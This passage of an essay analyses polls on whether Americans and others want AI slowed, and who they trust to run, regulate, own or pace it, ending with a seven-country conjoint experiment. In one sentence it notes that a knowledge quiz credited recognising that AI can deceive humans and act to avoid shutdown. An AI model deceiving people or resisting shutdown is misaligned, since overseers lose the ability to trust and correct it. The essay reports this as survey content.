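Yet *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that only 49% thought AI development was too fast that year. Another 30% thought the pace was fine, 2.5% thought it was too slow, and 19% were uncertain. So if the samples are comparable, at least 14% of adults supported banning smarter-than-human AI without saying that AI was developing too fast.

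It would be odd to want to ban superintelligence while being content with the pace of the industry trying to build it. Perhaps some respondents like chatbots and object only to what comes later, though the median respondent expected superintelligence in five years. Some of the extra support for a ban may also come from people's tendency to agree with whatever statement a survey presents.

### What a middle option does

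In 2023 the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, an American think tank, found that 72% of Americans preferred slowing AI down and 8% preferred speeding it up, according to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*. In response to a more detailed version of the question, 72% preferred slowing it down and 15% preferred speeding it up.

Months later, a different pollster found far less enthusiasm. Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* (2024) reports on a survey question that 1,000 adults answered between January 18 and 24, 2024. They read arguments that faster AI development would improve lives and make economies richer, and that slower development would avoid safety risks and disruption to workers. They then placed themselves on a scale from 1 (speed up) to 7 (slow down).

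| Position on the scale | Share |
|---|---|
| 1 (speed up AI development) | 9.6% |
| 2 | 4.2% |
| 3 | 10.5% |
| 4 (the middle) | 28.8% |
| 5 | 14.2% |
| 6 | 8.8% |
| 7 (slow down AI development) | 24.0% |

Adding up each side gives 47% for slowing, 24% for speeding up and 29% for neither. The most popular single answer was the middle.

A 4 could mean that the present pace is fine, that both reasons are persuasive, or that the respondent doesn't know. If Verasight had removed that option and those people had split like everyone else, the result would have been about 66% to 34% for slowing down. If all of them had chosen to slow down, it would have been 76% to 24%, almost exactly the split in the Harris poll. So a poll of the same public could find a minority or a three-quarters majority for slowing AI, depending on whether it offered a middle option.

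The middle option does not explain the whole gap between Verasight's results and those of the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute. Among respondents who took a side, 90% wanted to slow down in the simpler version of the institute's poll and 83% in the more detailed version, compared with 66% in Verasight's poll. Verasight mentioned the benefits of speed, which probably made speed more attractive to its respondents, but these are separate surveys, and only a split-sample experiment could isolate the cause.

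Slowing AI is also much more popular than stopping it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports from a September poll that Americans want to slow development but not stop it, even though most worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Older surveys found the same reluctance to reject AI. *Support for AI Development* (2024) covers 82 weekly surveys, starting in 2020, in which Americans rated how much they opposed or supported developing AI. The average never fell below the midpoint of the scale. But most of those answers came before ChatGPT, and opinion has since become more negative.

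### How opinion has changed

The longest American trend measures how people feel about AI's growing use rather than what they think of its pace. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) tracks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The table shows the share who were more concerned than excited.

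| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Concern about AI in Pew Research Center's surveys rose by 14 points between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, the first months in which the public could use ChatGPT. Pew worded its 2021 question slightly differently, but that hardly matters here because the big change came later. Concern has barely changed since that summer, although the models have improved enormously. If concern simply followed the speed of development, it should have kept rising.

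Overall concern has stayed flat since 2023, but it has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. Gallup (2026) also finds that attitudes have worsened most among young adults, though in its surveys with Bentley University, overall attitudes improved for two years before becoming less positive in 2026.

The nearest thing to a trend in views of AI's pace is the difference between the 2023 AIMS survey, in which 49% thought AI was moving too fast, and Pew's February 2026 poll, in which 63% did. Both surveys let people say they were unsure, and similar shares did (19% and 16%), so the missing option that separated the two YouGov polls cannot explain this gap. The gap probably reflects some real change, but it is hard to say how much because the two organisations used different wordings and panels.

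Asking the same people twice is a better way to measure change. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of one probability panel, in February–March and June–July, and 1,241 people answered both. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%, which is within sampling error. The share who opposed new data centres in their own area rose from 49% to 61%.

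Blocking data centres could slow AI more than many laws would, but people who oppose data centres may not be thinking about AI's pace. When Quinnipiac asked opponents about their reasons, 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. But the poll listed only those three reasons, so respondents could not say that AI was moving too fast.

### Who differs

Democrats are more likely than Republicans to think that AI is moving too fast, but the gap varies a lot between polls. In early May, YouGov found that 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans thought so. Its next poll found 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans, with independents lowest at 59%. In September, AP-NORC found 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans.

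Most of that widening came from Republicans. The September poll was taken just after several AI company leaders had called for a slowdown and while President Trump was resisting one, so some Republicans may have followed him. AP-NORC's different panel and wording could also explain the gap. To find out, one pollster would need to repeat its own question.

Polls disagree about how views on AI vary with age. YouGov found in early May that 79% of people aged 65 and over thought AI was moving too fast, compared with 64% of those under 30. In the September AP-NORC poll, according to Fortune, people under 30 were more concerned than those aged 60 and over. In the Harris poll, support for slow development was lowest among millennials, at 63%, compared with 74% of Generation Z, 77% of Generation X and 91% of baby boomers. Pew's trend suggests that young people's concern is rising toward that of older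 people, which would help to explain why older and newer polls disagree. But the YouGov and AP-NORC polls were only four months apart, so part of their disagreement must come from differences in their questions or panels.

The difference between women and men is more consistent. Women were more likely than men to favour the careful approach in Fox News's December poll, and more likely to say in January that the use of AI was moving too fast. In Quinnipiac's poll, 56% of women and 45% of men said AI was developing faster than they had expected.

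Using AI seems to change people's outlook on it more than their views on regulation. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. The two groups were much closer on regulation, with 71% of non-users and 63% of heavy users saying the government had done too little, though wanting more regulation is different from wanting slower development. Rutgers found that 48% of daily users were worried about AI, compared with half of all Americans, so familiarity does not appear to remove the worry.

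Bryson Gillette found that people who know more about AI are warier of it. Among those with high knowledge scores, 71% thought companies should never develop expert-level AI or should do so only once it is proven controllable, compared with 45% of those with low scores. The scoring partly explains this gap, because respondents earned points for recognising that AI can already deceive humans and take actions to avoid being shut down, which are good reasons to be wary. Among people who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert, support for unrestricted development was unusually high, at 46%.

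All these polls surveyed only Americans, so their results may not hold elsewhere. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) found Americans about as likely as people in European Union countries to think that AI needs careful management. But that study came out almost three years before ChatGPT and did not cover the pace of development, so it cannot show whether people in those countries now share the American view that AI is moving too fast.

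Support for slowing AI also varies with trust. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed the 2023 AIMS survey and found that people who trusted the government more were more likely to support both slowing AI and banning some kinds of it, while those who trusted AI companies more were less likely to. These correlations do not prove that trust causes the support. But they suggest that someone who distrusts both the government and AI companies is torn, wanting AI slowed because they distrust the companies but doubting the government that would have to slow it.

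## Whom people want in control of AI

Someone who distrusts both the government and AI companies may still trust others, such as a panel of scientists or a group of countries. Opinions also depend heavily on the kind of control. A person can want officials to regulate AI but be appalled at the idea of them running it. Pollsters have asked about running AI, regulating it, owning it and setting its pace, but they often combine two of these in one question.

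### Who should operate it

RAND, an American research institute, surveyed 2,000 adults in March and April 2025. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, describe the results. Respondents first rated, on a ten-point scale, how important it was for a responsible body to monitor and oversee AI systems at least as capable as humans. 48% chose 10, and 78% chose 6 or higher. RAND then asked "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" and offered seven answers in random order:

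- the US government
- a foreign government
- private firms
- a public-private partnership
- a multinational partnership
- no oversight necessary
- none of the above

"None of the above" was the most popular single answer. Among people who picked a substantive option, more than half chose one of the two partnerships, while the US government and private firms had moderate support. Sargent and colleagues conclude that Americans favour collaborative arrangements, though their abstract does not mention the "none of the above" responses.

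These rankings limit what the shares can be. If more than half of the people who named a controller chose one of the two partnerships, the more popular one won over a quarter of them. "None of the above" beat it, so at least about a fifth of the whole sample must have chosen "none of the above". That means at most about four-fifths of the sample named a controller, and the majority of them who chose a partnership could be 40% of everyone or less.

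The wording also makes the preference hard to interpret. Sargent and colleagues asked about managing and operating AI because they thought people would find that easier than abstract questions about governance, but they treat the answers as views on who should oversee it. Someone could want a public-private partnership to run the systems and a federal agency to inspect the partnership. One respondent might read "multinational partnership" as a group of governments, and another might read it as a joint venture between large companies.

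A partnership would not necessarily spread control widely, either. Respondents were not told that, in the international schemes Sargent and colleagues describe, a licensing body would deliberately restrict the most advanced models to a small set of approved institutions.

To find out which people preferred which controller, Sargent and colleagues fitted a multinomial logit model. For each option *j*, it estimates how a person's traits change the odds of choosing that option rather than "none of the above":

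log(P(*j*) / P(none)) = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* is a trait, such as how important a person thinks monitoring is. If the other traits stay the same, one more unit of *x* multiplies the odds by e to the power *b*. The table converts the main published coefficients into these multipliers. A dash means the effect was not statistically significant.

| Trait | Multinational partnership | Public-private partnership | US government | Private firms |
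|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of monitoring AI, per point | 1.23 | – | 1.12 | 0.91 |
| Importance of US leadership in AI, per point | 1.18 | 1.28 | 1.26 | 1.19 |
| Concern about Chinese leadership, per point | – | – | 1.14 | 1.11 |
| Man rather than woman | 1.38 | 2.57 | – | 2.58 |
| Household income of $100,000 or more, rather than under $25,000 | 2.25 | 2.93 | – | – |

Someone who rated the need for monitoring at 10 rather than 5 had about 2.8 times the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above", and about 1.7 times the odds of choosing the US government. People more concerned about China were more likely to favor the US government and private firms, but their support for a multinational partnership was not significantly lower. These are correlations, so they don't show that persuading people of the need for monitoring would increase their support for a multinational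 partnership.

### What "none of the above" means

Sargent and colleagues interpret "none of the above" as having no opinion or preferring not to answer. Other polls give this some support, since about a third of people usually say they are unsure who should control AI when pollsters offer that option. In RAND's regression, people who cared about American leadership in AI were more likely to choose each listed option over "none of the above", which also suggests that the answer attracted people with little interest in the subject. It seems not to have been mainly a protest by people alarmed about AI, because those who cared most about monitoring leaned towards a multinational partnership or the US government instead.

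But respondents who chose "none of the above" could have meant it literally rather than as "I don't know". The list of controllers included no non-profits, although RAND's monitoring question had mentioned one as a possible overseer. It also left out independent experts, who come first in other polls. "None of the above" was also the only suitable answer for people who think that no one should build such systems.

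Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* describes a July 2026 YouGov survey of 1,275 adults for the Little Tech Association, a lobby group for smaller technology companies. Nearly half trusted none of the listed institutions to manage AI. The list included small businesses, large tech companies, state and local officials, Congress and the Trump administration.

RAND's "none of the above" group probably includes both people who have no opinion and people who reject every candidate. Separate "not sure" and "none of these" answers would have distinguished them. The difference matters to anyone proposing a new authority over AI, since the first group might accept it and the second might resist it.

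### Who should regulate it

In the Fox News poll of December 2025, voters were split on who should regulate AI. According to Balara, 28% chose the tech industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, while about 1 in 10 wanted no regulation. The industry was the only private option and the most common choice, but 61% of voters chose one of the three government options.

When people can give responsibility to several bodies, many do. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that in May 54% of voters gave the tech industry a great deal of responsibility, 51% the federal government and 39% the states. Gallup found that 54% of adults wanted the US government to create rules for private AI companies, and that about as many wanted the companies to create a shared set of rules. Responsibility is also different from authority.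 For example, a parent may hold a toy company responsible for making its toys safe without wanting it to write the safety law.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) found that people in several countries tend to prefer public rules to private self-regulation when asked to choose. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports that a similar majority of Americans supports binding oversight.

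Opinion is less settled on which level of government should regulate AI. In February and March 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, and 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states and 33% were not sure. In the Fox News poll, slightly more people chose the states than Congress. This may be because the name "Congress" appeals to people less than "the federal government". In June 2026, 9% of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in Congress, compared with 20% for large technology companies, according to Gallup (2026).

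Trust in the federal government to regulate AI depends heavily on party. Republicans used to be more skeptical, but Democrats now are. The table, from Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), shows the share of each party with little or no confidence in the government as a regulator. Each party's figure includes independents who lean towards it.

| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
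|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

Between the two surveys, Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president. Democrats' distrust of the government rose by 20 points and Republicans' fell by 9, so many people seem to have been judging the administration rather than the government's lasting ability to regulate. Confidence in companies also split along party lines, although the national total did not change.

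Some people want the federal government to regulate AI even though they distrust it. In Annenberg's survey, 57% of Democrats wanted the federal government to take the lead. Pew surveyed people during the same weeks and found that 74% of Democrats had little or no confidence in that government. Unless the two samples were very different, at least 31% of Democrats held both views. They may expect a federal law to outlast the president they dislike, or think fifty sets of state rules would be worse.

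### Independent experts

Whenever pollsters include experts as an option, people trust them most. Fathom's *AI Governance* reports a spring 2026 survey on whom Americans trust to ensure that AI has guardrails. Anthropic (2026) commissioned YouGov to survey 51,993 people aged 16 and over in November and December 2025, and asked whom they trusted to make decisions about how AI is developed and used.

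| Trusted | Fathom: to ensure guardrails | Anthropic: to make decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Independent experts | 71% | 43% |
| Tech or AI companies | 61% | 15% |
| Federal agencies or federal government | 51% | 20% |
| Elected officials | 37% | not listed |
| International bodies | not listed | 20% |
| State and local government | not listed | 19% |

Every figure in Fathom's survey is higher than its counterpart in Anthropic's, possibly because the answer formats differ. But companies also fall from second place in Fathom's survey to last in Anthropic's, perhaps because the questions differ. A company that builds a model has to install its guardrails, so people may trust it to do that without trusting it to decide what the model is for.

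Both organisations have a stake in the subject. Anthropic sells frontier AI, though it published a result in which AI companies came last. Fathom takes no money from corporations, but it argues for giving outside experts a formal role in oversight, and its survey results favour such experts.

"Independent experts" is also an unusually flattering description, since both words are favorable. In practice, somebody would have to appoint the experts, pay them and give their decisions legal force. If the president appointed them, many Democrats might trust them no more than they now trust the government, and if the companies paid them, Karpf's warning about evaluators who hope for a job at Anthropic would apply.

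### Trust in other countries

Americans are more doubtful of their own government's ability to regulate AI than most people Pew has surveyed. *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that across 25 countries, a median of 55% of adults trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively and 32% did not. Trust ranged from 89% in India to 22% in Greece. The median counts those two countries equally despite their different populations, so 55% is not the share of the world's people who trust their governments to regulate AI.

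Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) reports how much people trust each of these three foreign powers to regulate AI. Pew interviewed 28,333 people outside the United States between January and April 2025, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025).

| Trust to regulate AI effectively | Median of 25 countries: trust | Median: do not trust | Americans: trust | Americans: do not trust |
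|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own country | 55% | 32% | 44% | 47% |
| European Union | 53% | 34% | 43% | 40% |
| United States | 37% | 48% | 44% | 47% |
| China | 27% | 60% | 13% | 76% |

These results are awkward for the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, which would begin with an executive council of the United States and China, the two powers that most of the surveyed publics trust least. In Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia, though, people are more likely to trust China on AI than to distrust it. Pew also did not ask about a joint body, and people might trust two rivals who check each other more than either one alone.

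Much of this trust seems to reflect general goodwill rather than a judgement about AI. In Turkey, 57% of people with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. In most places, supporters of a governing party were also more likely to trust their own country to regulate AI. In 2025, 54% of American Republicans trusted the US government when their party was in power, compared with 36% of Democrats.

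In 19 of the countries, people who were more excited than concerned about AI also trusted their own country more to regulate it. In Greece the gap was 35 points. The people with the most reason to want AI slowed down therefore often have the least trust in the government that would have to do it. Yet Bullock and colleagues found that Americans who trusted the government more were more likely to support slowing AI. Both findings can be true if concern makes people want a slowdown and distrust makes them doubt that a government could manage one.

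### Who should set its pace

Few pollsters ask directly who should decide when companies may train or release a stronger model. The closest question is in Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026). The survey covered 1,690 adults on June 18–19, shortly after a dispute broke out between the US government and Anthropic over the safety of a new model. Of those surveyed, 81% supported letting the federal government stop a company from releasing an AI system "found to pose a risk". Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports almost equal support among Democrats (83%) and Republicans (80%).

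Verasight did not specify how large the risk had to be or who would establish it. It also gave respondents no way to say that they were unsure. When it did so in other questions, support for the government was lower:

| Question | Government | Companies | Not sure or not familiar enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should generally have the final say in disputes over AI safety? | 49% | 15% | 35% |
| Who is more trusted to determine whether the disputed Anthropic model is safe? | 30% | 14% | 56% |

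People preferred the government to the companies by roughly three to one in general and two to one in a specific case. But most did not feel able to choose in the real dispute, which suggests that majority approval of a power in principle does not mean that most people will have a view when officials use it.

People also seem less interested in slowing AI when they can choose other remedies. Anthropic gave respondents a list of things that might keep AI development in humanity's interest and let them pick three. 47% chose holding companies legally liable for harm, 44% prioritising safety over growth, 29% independent watchdogs with real power and 27% slowing development for safety. Sacks expects liability, the most popular choice, to be one of two things that keep companies in check without an approval regime. But the percentages count a respondent's third preference as much as their first,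 and "safety over growth" may appeal to many people who want AI slowed.

### Who should own it

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would give the public half of the stock in the largest American AI companies. Sanders said the government would pay nothing for the stock (Fortune, 2026). Companies that also have other businesses would have to separate them, so that the public owned a share of only the AI business.

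Verasight ran a split-sample experiment in which half the respondents read that "a Senator" had proposed making AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public". The other half read the same text with Sanders named.

| Version | Strongly support | Somewhat support | Somewhat oppose | Strongly oppose | Total support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A Senator" (849 people) | 21% | 48% | 20% | 12% | 69% |
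| Senator Bernie Sanders (841 people) | 24% | 40% | 21% | 15% | 64% |

Total support was five points lower with Sanders' name attached, while strong support and strong opposition were both slightly higher. Allowing for weighting, the margin of error on the difference is also about five points, so the overall drop could be due to chance. The effect looks more substantial among Republicans, whose support fell from 59% to 48%, as one would expect when people learn that a proposal comes from a prominent left-wing opponent.

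Even the lower figure is high for such a radical policy, but it probably overstates how firmly people hold the view. Verasight offered no "not sure" option, most supporters chose the weaker form of support, and respondents read nothing about the disadvantages. According to TNW's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* (2026), the main objections are that the transfer would take private property, discourage investment and drive AI development abroad.

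It is also unclear whether supporters wanted control of the companies or a share of their profits, because Verasight's question did not specify whether the fund could vote its stock or who would appoint its managers. Stock normally carries votes, so whoever voted the fund's half could strongly influence how fast a company trained new models. If ministers or a president appointed the fund's managers, public ownership would concentrate control in the state. The companies' present managers would remain in charge if the fund could only collect dividends.

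The evidence suggests that people mainly want a share of the money. Fathom found that 71% supported a sovereign wealth fund, a state investment fund held for the public, to share the wealth that AI generates. That is close to Verasight's 69%, although Fathom presented the fund as a way to help workers. In Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026), 63% agreed that AI mainly benefits wealthy investors and big corporations rather than ordinary Americans. People who believe that may want a dividend without wanting the government to decide which AI models are trained.

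### Big tech or big government

Some pollsters ask about the fear of concentrated power without mentioning AI. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports that in June 2026, 52% of voters thought Big Tech was the greater threat to the country's future and 47% thought big government was. In 2019, 58% chose big government and 35% chose Big Tech.

Gallup seems to have found the opposite. Since 1965 it has asked Americans whether big government, big business or big labor will threaten the country most in years to come (Axios, 2026). Gallup's *Perceived Threat From Big Business Growing* reports that government came first, as it always has, with 57% in the poll of December 1–15, 2025. That month Gallup also tried a version with "big technology" as a fourth option.

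| Poll | Big government | Big technology | Big business | Big labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 2019 | 58% | 35% | not offered | not offered |
| Gallup, December 2025, usual version | 57% | not offered | 37% | 5% |
| Gallup, December 2025, with technology | 45% | 32% | 20% | 3% |
| Fox News, June 2026 | 47% | 52% | not offered | not offered |

The Gallup and Fox News results differ mostly because the polls' answer options divide companies differently. In Gallup's four-option version, technology and business together drew 52%, the same share that chose Big Tech in the Fox News poll. Government came first in Gallup's version only because people worried about corporations were split between two options. The match is partly coincidence, since Fox News interviewed registered voters six months later, but the two polls do not contradict each other.

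Adding technology to Gallup's list also seems to have reduced the share of people who chose government, which was 12 points lower than in the usual version. Perhaps some people don't think of Google or OpenAI when they hear "big business". But Gallup used an online sample for the new version, so some of the gap may come from differences between the samples.

With technology on the list, 60% of Republicans still named government as the biggest threat, while Democrats divided almost evenly among government (35%), technology (34%) and business (29%). In Gallup's usual version of the question, 51% of Democrats named government in 2016, but 56% named business in 2025.

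None of these questions lets a person choose both threats, so someone who fears a surveillance state and a corporate monopoly equally is counted as fearing only one. Many more people express suspicion of companies when the question is about companies alone. In the Little Tech Association's poll, 71% thought large tech companies and their chief executives had too much power and 2% thought they had too little. The association had an interest in asking, because its members compete with those companies. But CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) also reports that big majorities think AI companies promote AI to give themselves more power. In the same poll, two-thirds doubted that government policy would ensure AI is used appropriately.

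Many people extend that suspicion to the regulations AI companies propose. In a Verasight poll, 43% thought these proposals were mainly meant to benefit the companies by favouring established firms and blocking competition, while only 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. Many people therefore share the suspicion behind Sacks' accusation of regulatory capture, even though most of them want stricter rules than he does.

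In the Little Tech Association's poll, 68% supported using existing antitrust laws against tech companies and 3% opposed it. Antitrust enforcement needs a strong government, but it can reduce corporate power by dispersing ownership instead of moving it to the state.

### Government rules without government-run AI

The distinction between regulating and operating AI explains some answers that seem contradictory. In Anthropic's survey, 71% wanted the government involved in the development and regulation of AI, but only 20% trusted the federal government to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. A majority wanted more than a minimal government role in only two of eight areas, privacy and child safety.

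RAND's survey provides better evidence because it asked the same people about oversight and operation. At least 78% rated oversight 6 or higher. Fewer than 40% can have chosen the US government as the operator they would trust most to manage and operate advanced AI, because the partnerships received more than half of the substantive answers and "none of the above" made up at least about a fifth of the total. So at least 38% of respondents, and probably many more, considered oversight important but did not choose the US government as the operator.

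Americans distinguished between building AI and managing it before ChatGPT existed. GovAI (2019) found that they most trusted the US military and universities to build AI, but trusted tech companies and non-governmental organisations more than the government to manage it. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* describes trust in governmental, corporate and mixed institutions as only low to moderate.

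Still, the public does not entirely reject a state role in building or running AI. When Fathom made people choose between public AI infrastructure and leaving it to private companies, 50% chose the public option and 37% the private one. But only 36% rated government-built infrastructure as very important, and "infrastructure" could mean computers for university researchers rather than a state-run rival to ChatGPT. A government that wanted to license frontier models could reasonably cite these polls as evidence of public support for rules, but they are much weaker evidence of support for taking over the models.

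## An experiment that makes people weigh safety, government and international rules together

Most polls on AI ask about one thing at a time, so a person can demand safety in one answer and reject the government in the next without choosing between them. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg ran a conjoint experiment that made people choose. It included 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country. Respondents compared proposals for regulating AI that differed in their aim, who wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international.

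The respondents belonged to the opt-in online panels of a survey company, Dynata, which set quotas for age, gender and education.

### One choice task

Each task put two proposals side by side, as in this example:

| Feature | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What the regulation would strengthen | People's safety against AI harms | Technological innovation in AI |
| Who would develop it | Government authorities | Technology firms |
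| Where it would apply | National level | International level |

Respondents picked the proposal they preferred, then rated each one from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). Someone who wants safety but distrusts the government has to decide which concern matters more.

Each participant completed nine tasks: three about AI in the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare. Before each set of three, participants read a short text describing a hope and a worry. For the workplace, the hope was higher productivity and growth, and the worry was that AI could replace many jobs.

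Three features with two versions each make eight possible proposals. The software drew the pairs at random but never showed the same proposal twice in one task.

### How to compute a marginal mean

A marginal mean measures how favourably people view proposals with a given feature, ignoring everything else about them, according to the definition quoted in marginaleffects' *Conjoint experiments*, a guide to a statistics package. Suppose that somebody completes these four tasks:

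| Task | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Safety, government, national | Innovation, firms, international | 1 |
| B | Safety, firms, national | Safety, government, international | 2 |
| C | Innovation, government, international | Safety, firms, international | 1 |
| D | Innovation, firms, national | Safety, government, national | 2 |

To find the marginal mean for safety:

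1. Pick out every proposal that aims at safety. There are five.
2. Give each a 1 if the person chose it and a 0 if not. In order, they score 1, 0, 1, 0 and 1.
3. Take the average, which is 3/5, or 60%.

The three innovation proposals score 0, 1 and 0, so the marginal mean for innovation is 33%. In symbols, the marginal mean is E[*Y* | *X* = *l*], the average of the choice *Y* among proposals whose feature *X* has the value *l*.

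Lundgren and Tallberg used 256,302 proposals, half of which aimed at safety. They weighted the respondents and adjusted for the fact that nine answers from one person are not independent.

Task B shows why a marginal mean understates a preference. Both proposals aim at safety, so one safety proposal wins and another loses whichever the person chooses, which pulls the average towards 50%. In tasks A, C and D, only one proposal aims at safety. The safety proposal won two of those three tasks, or 67%, although safety's marginal mean is 60%.

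In the real experiment, both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of tasks, because three of the seven proposals that could appear opposite any given one share its aim. Correcting for this matters a good deal when interpreting the results.

### What people chose

Respondents chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%, a gap of roughly 12 points. If *p* is how often safety won when it was at stake, then

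0.43 × 0.5 + 0.57 × *p* = 0.56,

which makes *p* about 61%.

The other two gaps were 2.9 points each, about a quarter of that size. When one option had government and the other had technology firms, people chose the one with government about 52.5% of the time. They chose international rules over national ones about as often.

The features hardly affected one another, so adding their separate effects gives a fair estimate of how each complete proposal would do. The table shows these estimates for all eight proposals, calculated from the published regression coefficients.

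| Aim | Rule-maker | Level | Chosen | Average rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Government | International | 59% | 4.8 |
| Safety | Firms | International | 56% | 4.7 |
| Safety | Government | National | 56% | 4.7 |
| Safety | Firms | National | 53% | 4.7 |
| Innovation | Government | International | 47% | 4.6 |
| Innovation | Firms | International | 44% | 4.5 |
| Innovation | Government | National | 44% | 4.5 |
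| Innovation | Firms | National | 41% | 4.5 |

Even the least popular safety proposal did better than the most popular innovation proposal. On average, people cared more about what a rule was for than about who wrote it or how far it reached. Lundgren and Tallberg liken the proposal in the bottom row to current American policy, which they consider out of step with public preferences and so less likely to be trusted.

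These preferences look milder in the ratings. The highest-rated and lowest-rated proposals differ by only about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, and people leaned slightly towards supporting every proposal.

The advantage of safety was about 1.3 points larger under government than under firms, a difference that could be due to chance. It would have been smaller under government if people who feared state power had backed away from safety rules once the government wrote them. So there is no sign that distrust of government cancels the wish for safety, at least on average and when the proposal mentions no new powers.

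The preference for government rules is also fragile. Lundgren and Tallberg showed the three topics in random order. Compared with the first set of tasks, the preference was 4.0 points stronger in the second and 2.9 points stronger in the third. Since the average over all three was 2.9, it must have been about half a point in the first set, which is indistinguishable from zero. People may have worked out a view as they went along, or had none to begin with. The preference for safety did not change significantly with the order.

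A proposal's position on the screen affected choices more than its author did. Respondents chose Proposal 1 in 55.8% of tasks, although the features were equally common on both sides. This preference doesn't bias the marginal means, because it helps every feature equally, but it suggests that many choices were close to random. About 39% of respondents failed an attention check in which they had to tick only "Radio" and "TikTok" in a list of news sources. The check was hard, and those who passed had, if anything, slightly stronger preferences.

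The preference for safety varied little by topic, from 12 points in policing to 14 in warfare, but preferences about who should make the rules varied more. People preferred government to firms by 4.6 points in policing and 3.4 in warfare, but had no clear preference in the workplace, where firms already run most of the AI. The preference for international rules was strongest in warfare, at 5 points, compared with about 2 in policing and the workplace.

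### Seven countries

The pooled result averages over large differences. The table gives the gaps between marginal means in percentage points. A minus sign means people preferred the opposite, and an asterisk marks a gap that is not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
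| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 |
| All seven | 12.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

Americans chose safety in about 65% of the tasks where it was at stake, people in Britain in about 69%, and people in China in 51%. But Chinese respondents agreed more strongly than those in any other country that AI requires regulation, averaging 5.6 out of 7, compared with 5.4 in the United States and 4.8 in India. Support for regulating AI is evidently a separate attitude from wanting safety put ahead of innovation.

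The preference for safety is not statistically significant in India or China, but the Chinese estimate is more precise. Its 95% confidence interval ends below 3 points, so any preference for safety in China is small. In India, the true gap could be zero or as much as 6 points. Few Indians with little schooling joined the panel, so the weights count some respondents as 17 people and others as less than a third of one. By Kish's approximation, this gives the 2,060 Indian interviews roughly the precision of 310 equally weighted ones. Without weights, the preference for safety is significant in both countries.

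Each country has about the same influence on the pooled figures. Most people in the seven countries live in China or India, so an average weighted by population would show a much smaller preference for safety.

China also accounts for just over half of the pooled preference for government rules. The average gap is 2.9 points across all seven countries, but 1.6 points without China. Brazilians slightly preferred rules made by firms. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people are more open to private rules where the state is less able to govern a complex technology, which is plausible but hard to test with seven countries.

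### Elites, trust and fear

Lundgren and Tallberg also compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who had a high level of education, a high income and a professional or managerial job, with 6,446 who had none of the three. The preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker among the elite, and the preference for government over firms was 8.6 points stronger. The two groups did not differ significantly on international rules.

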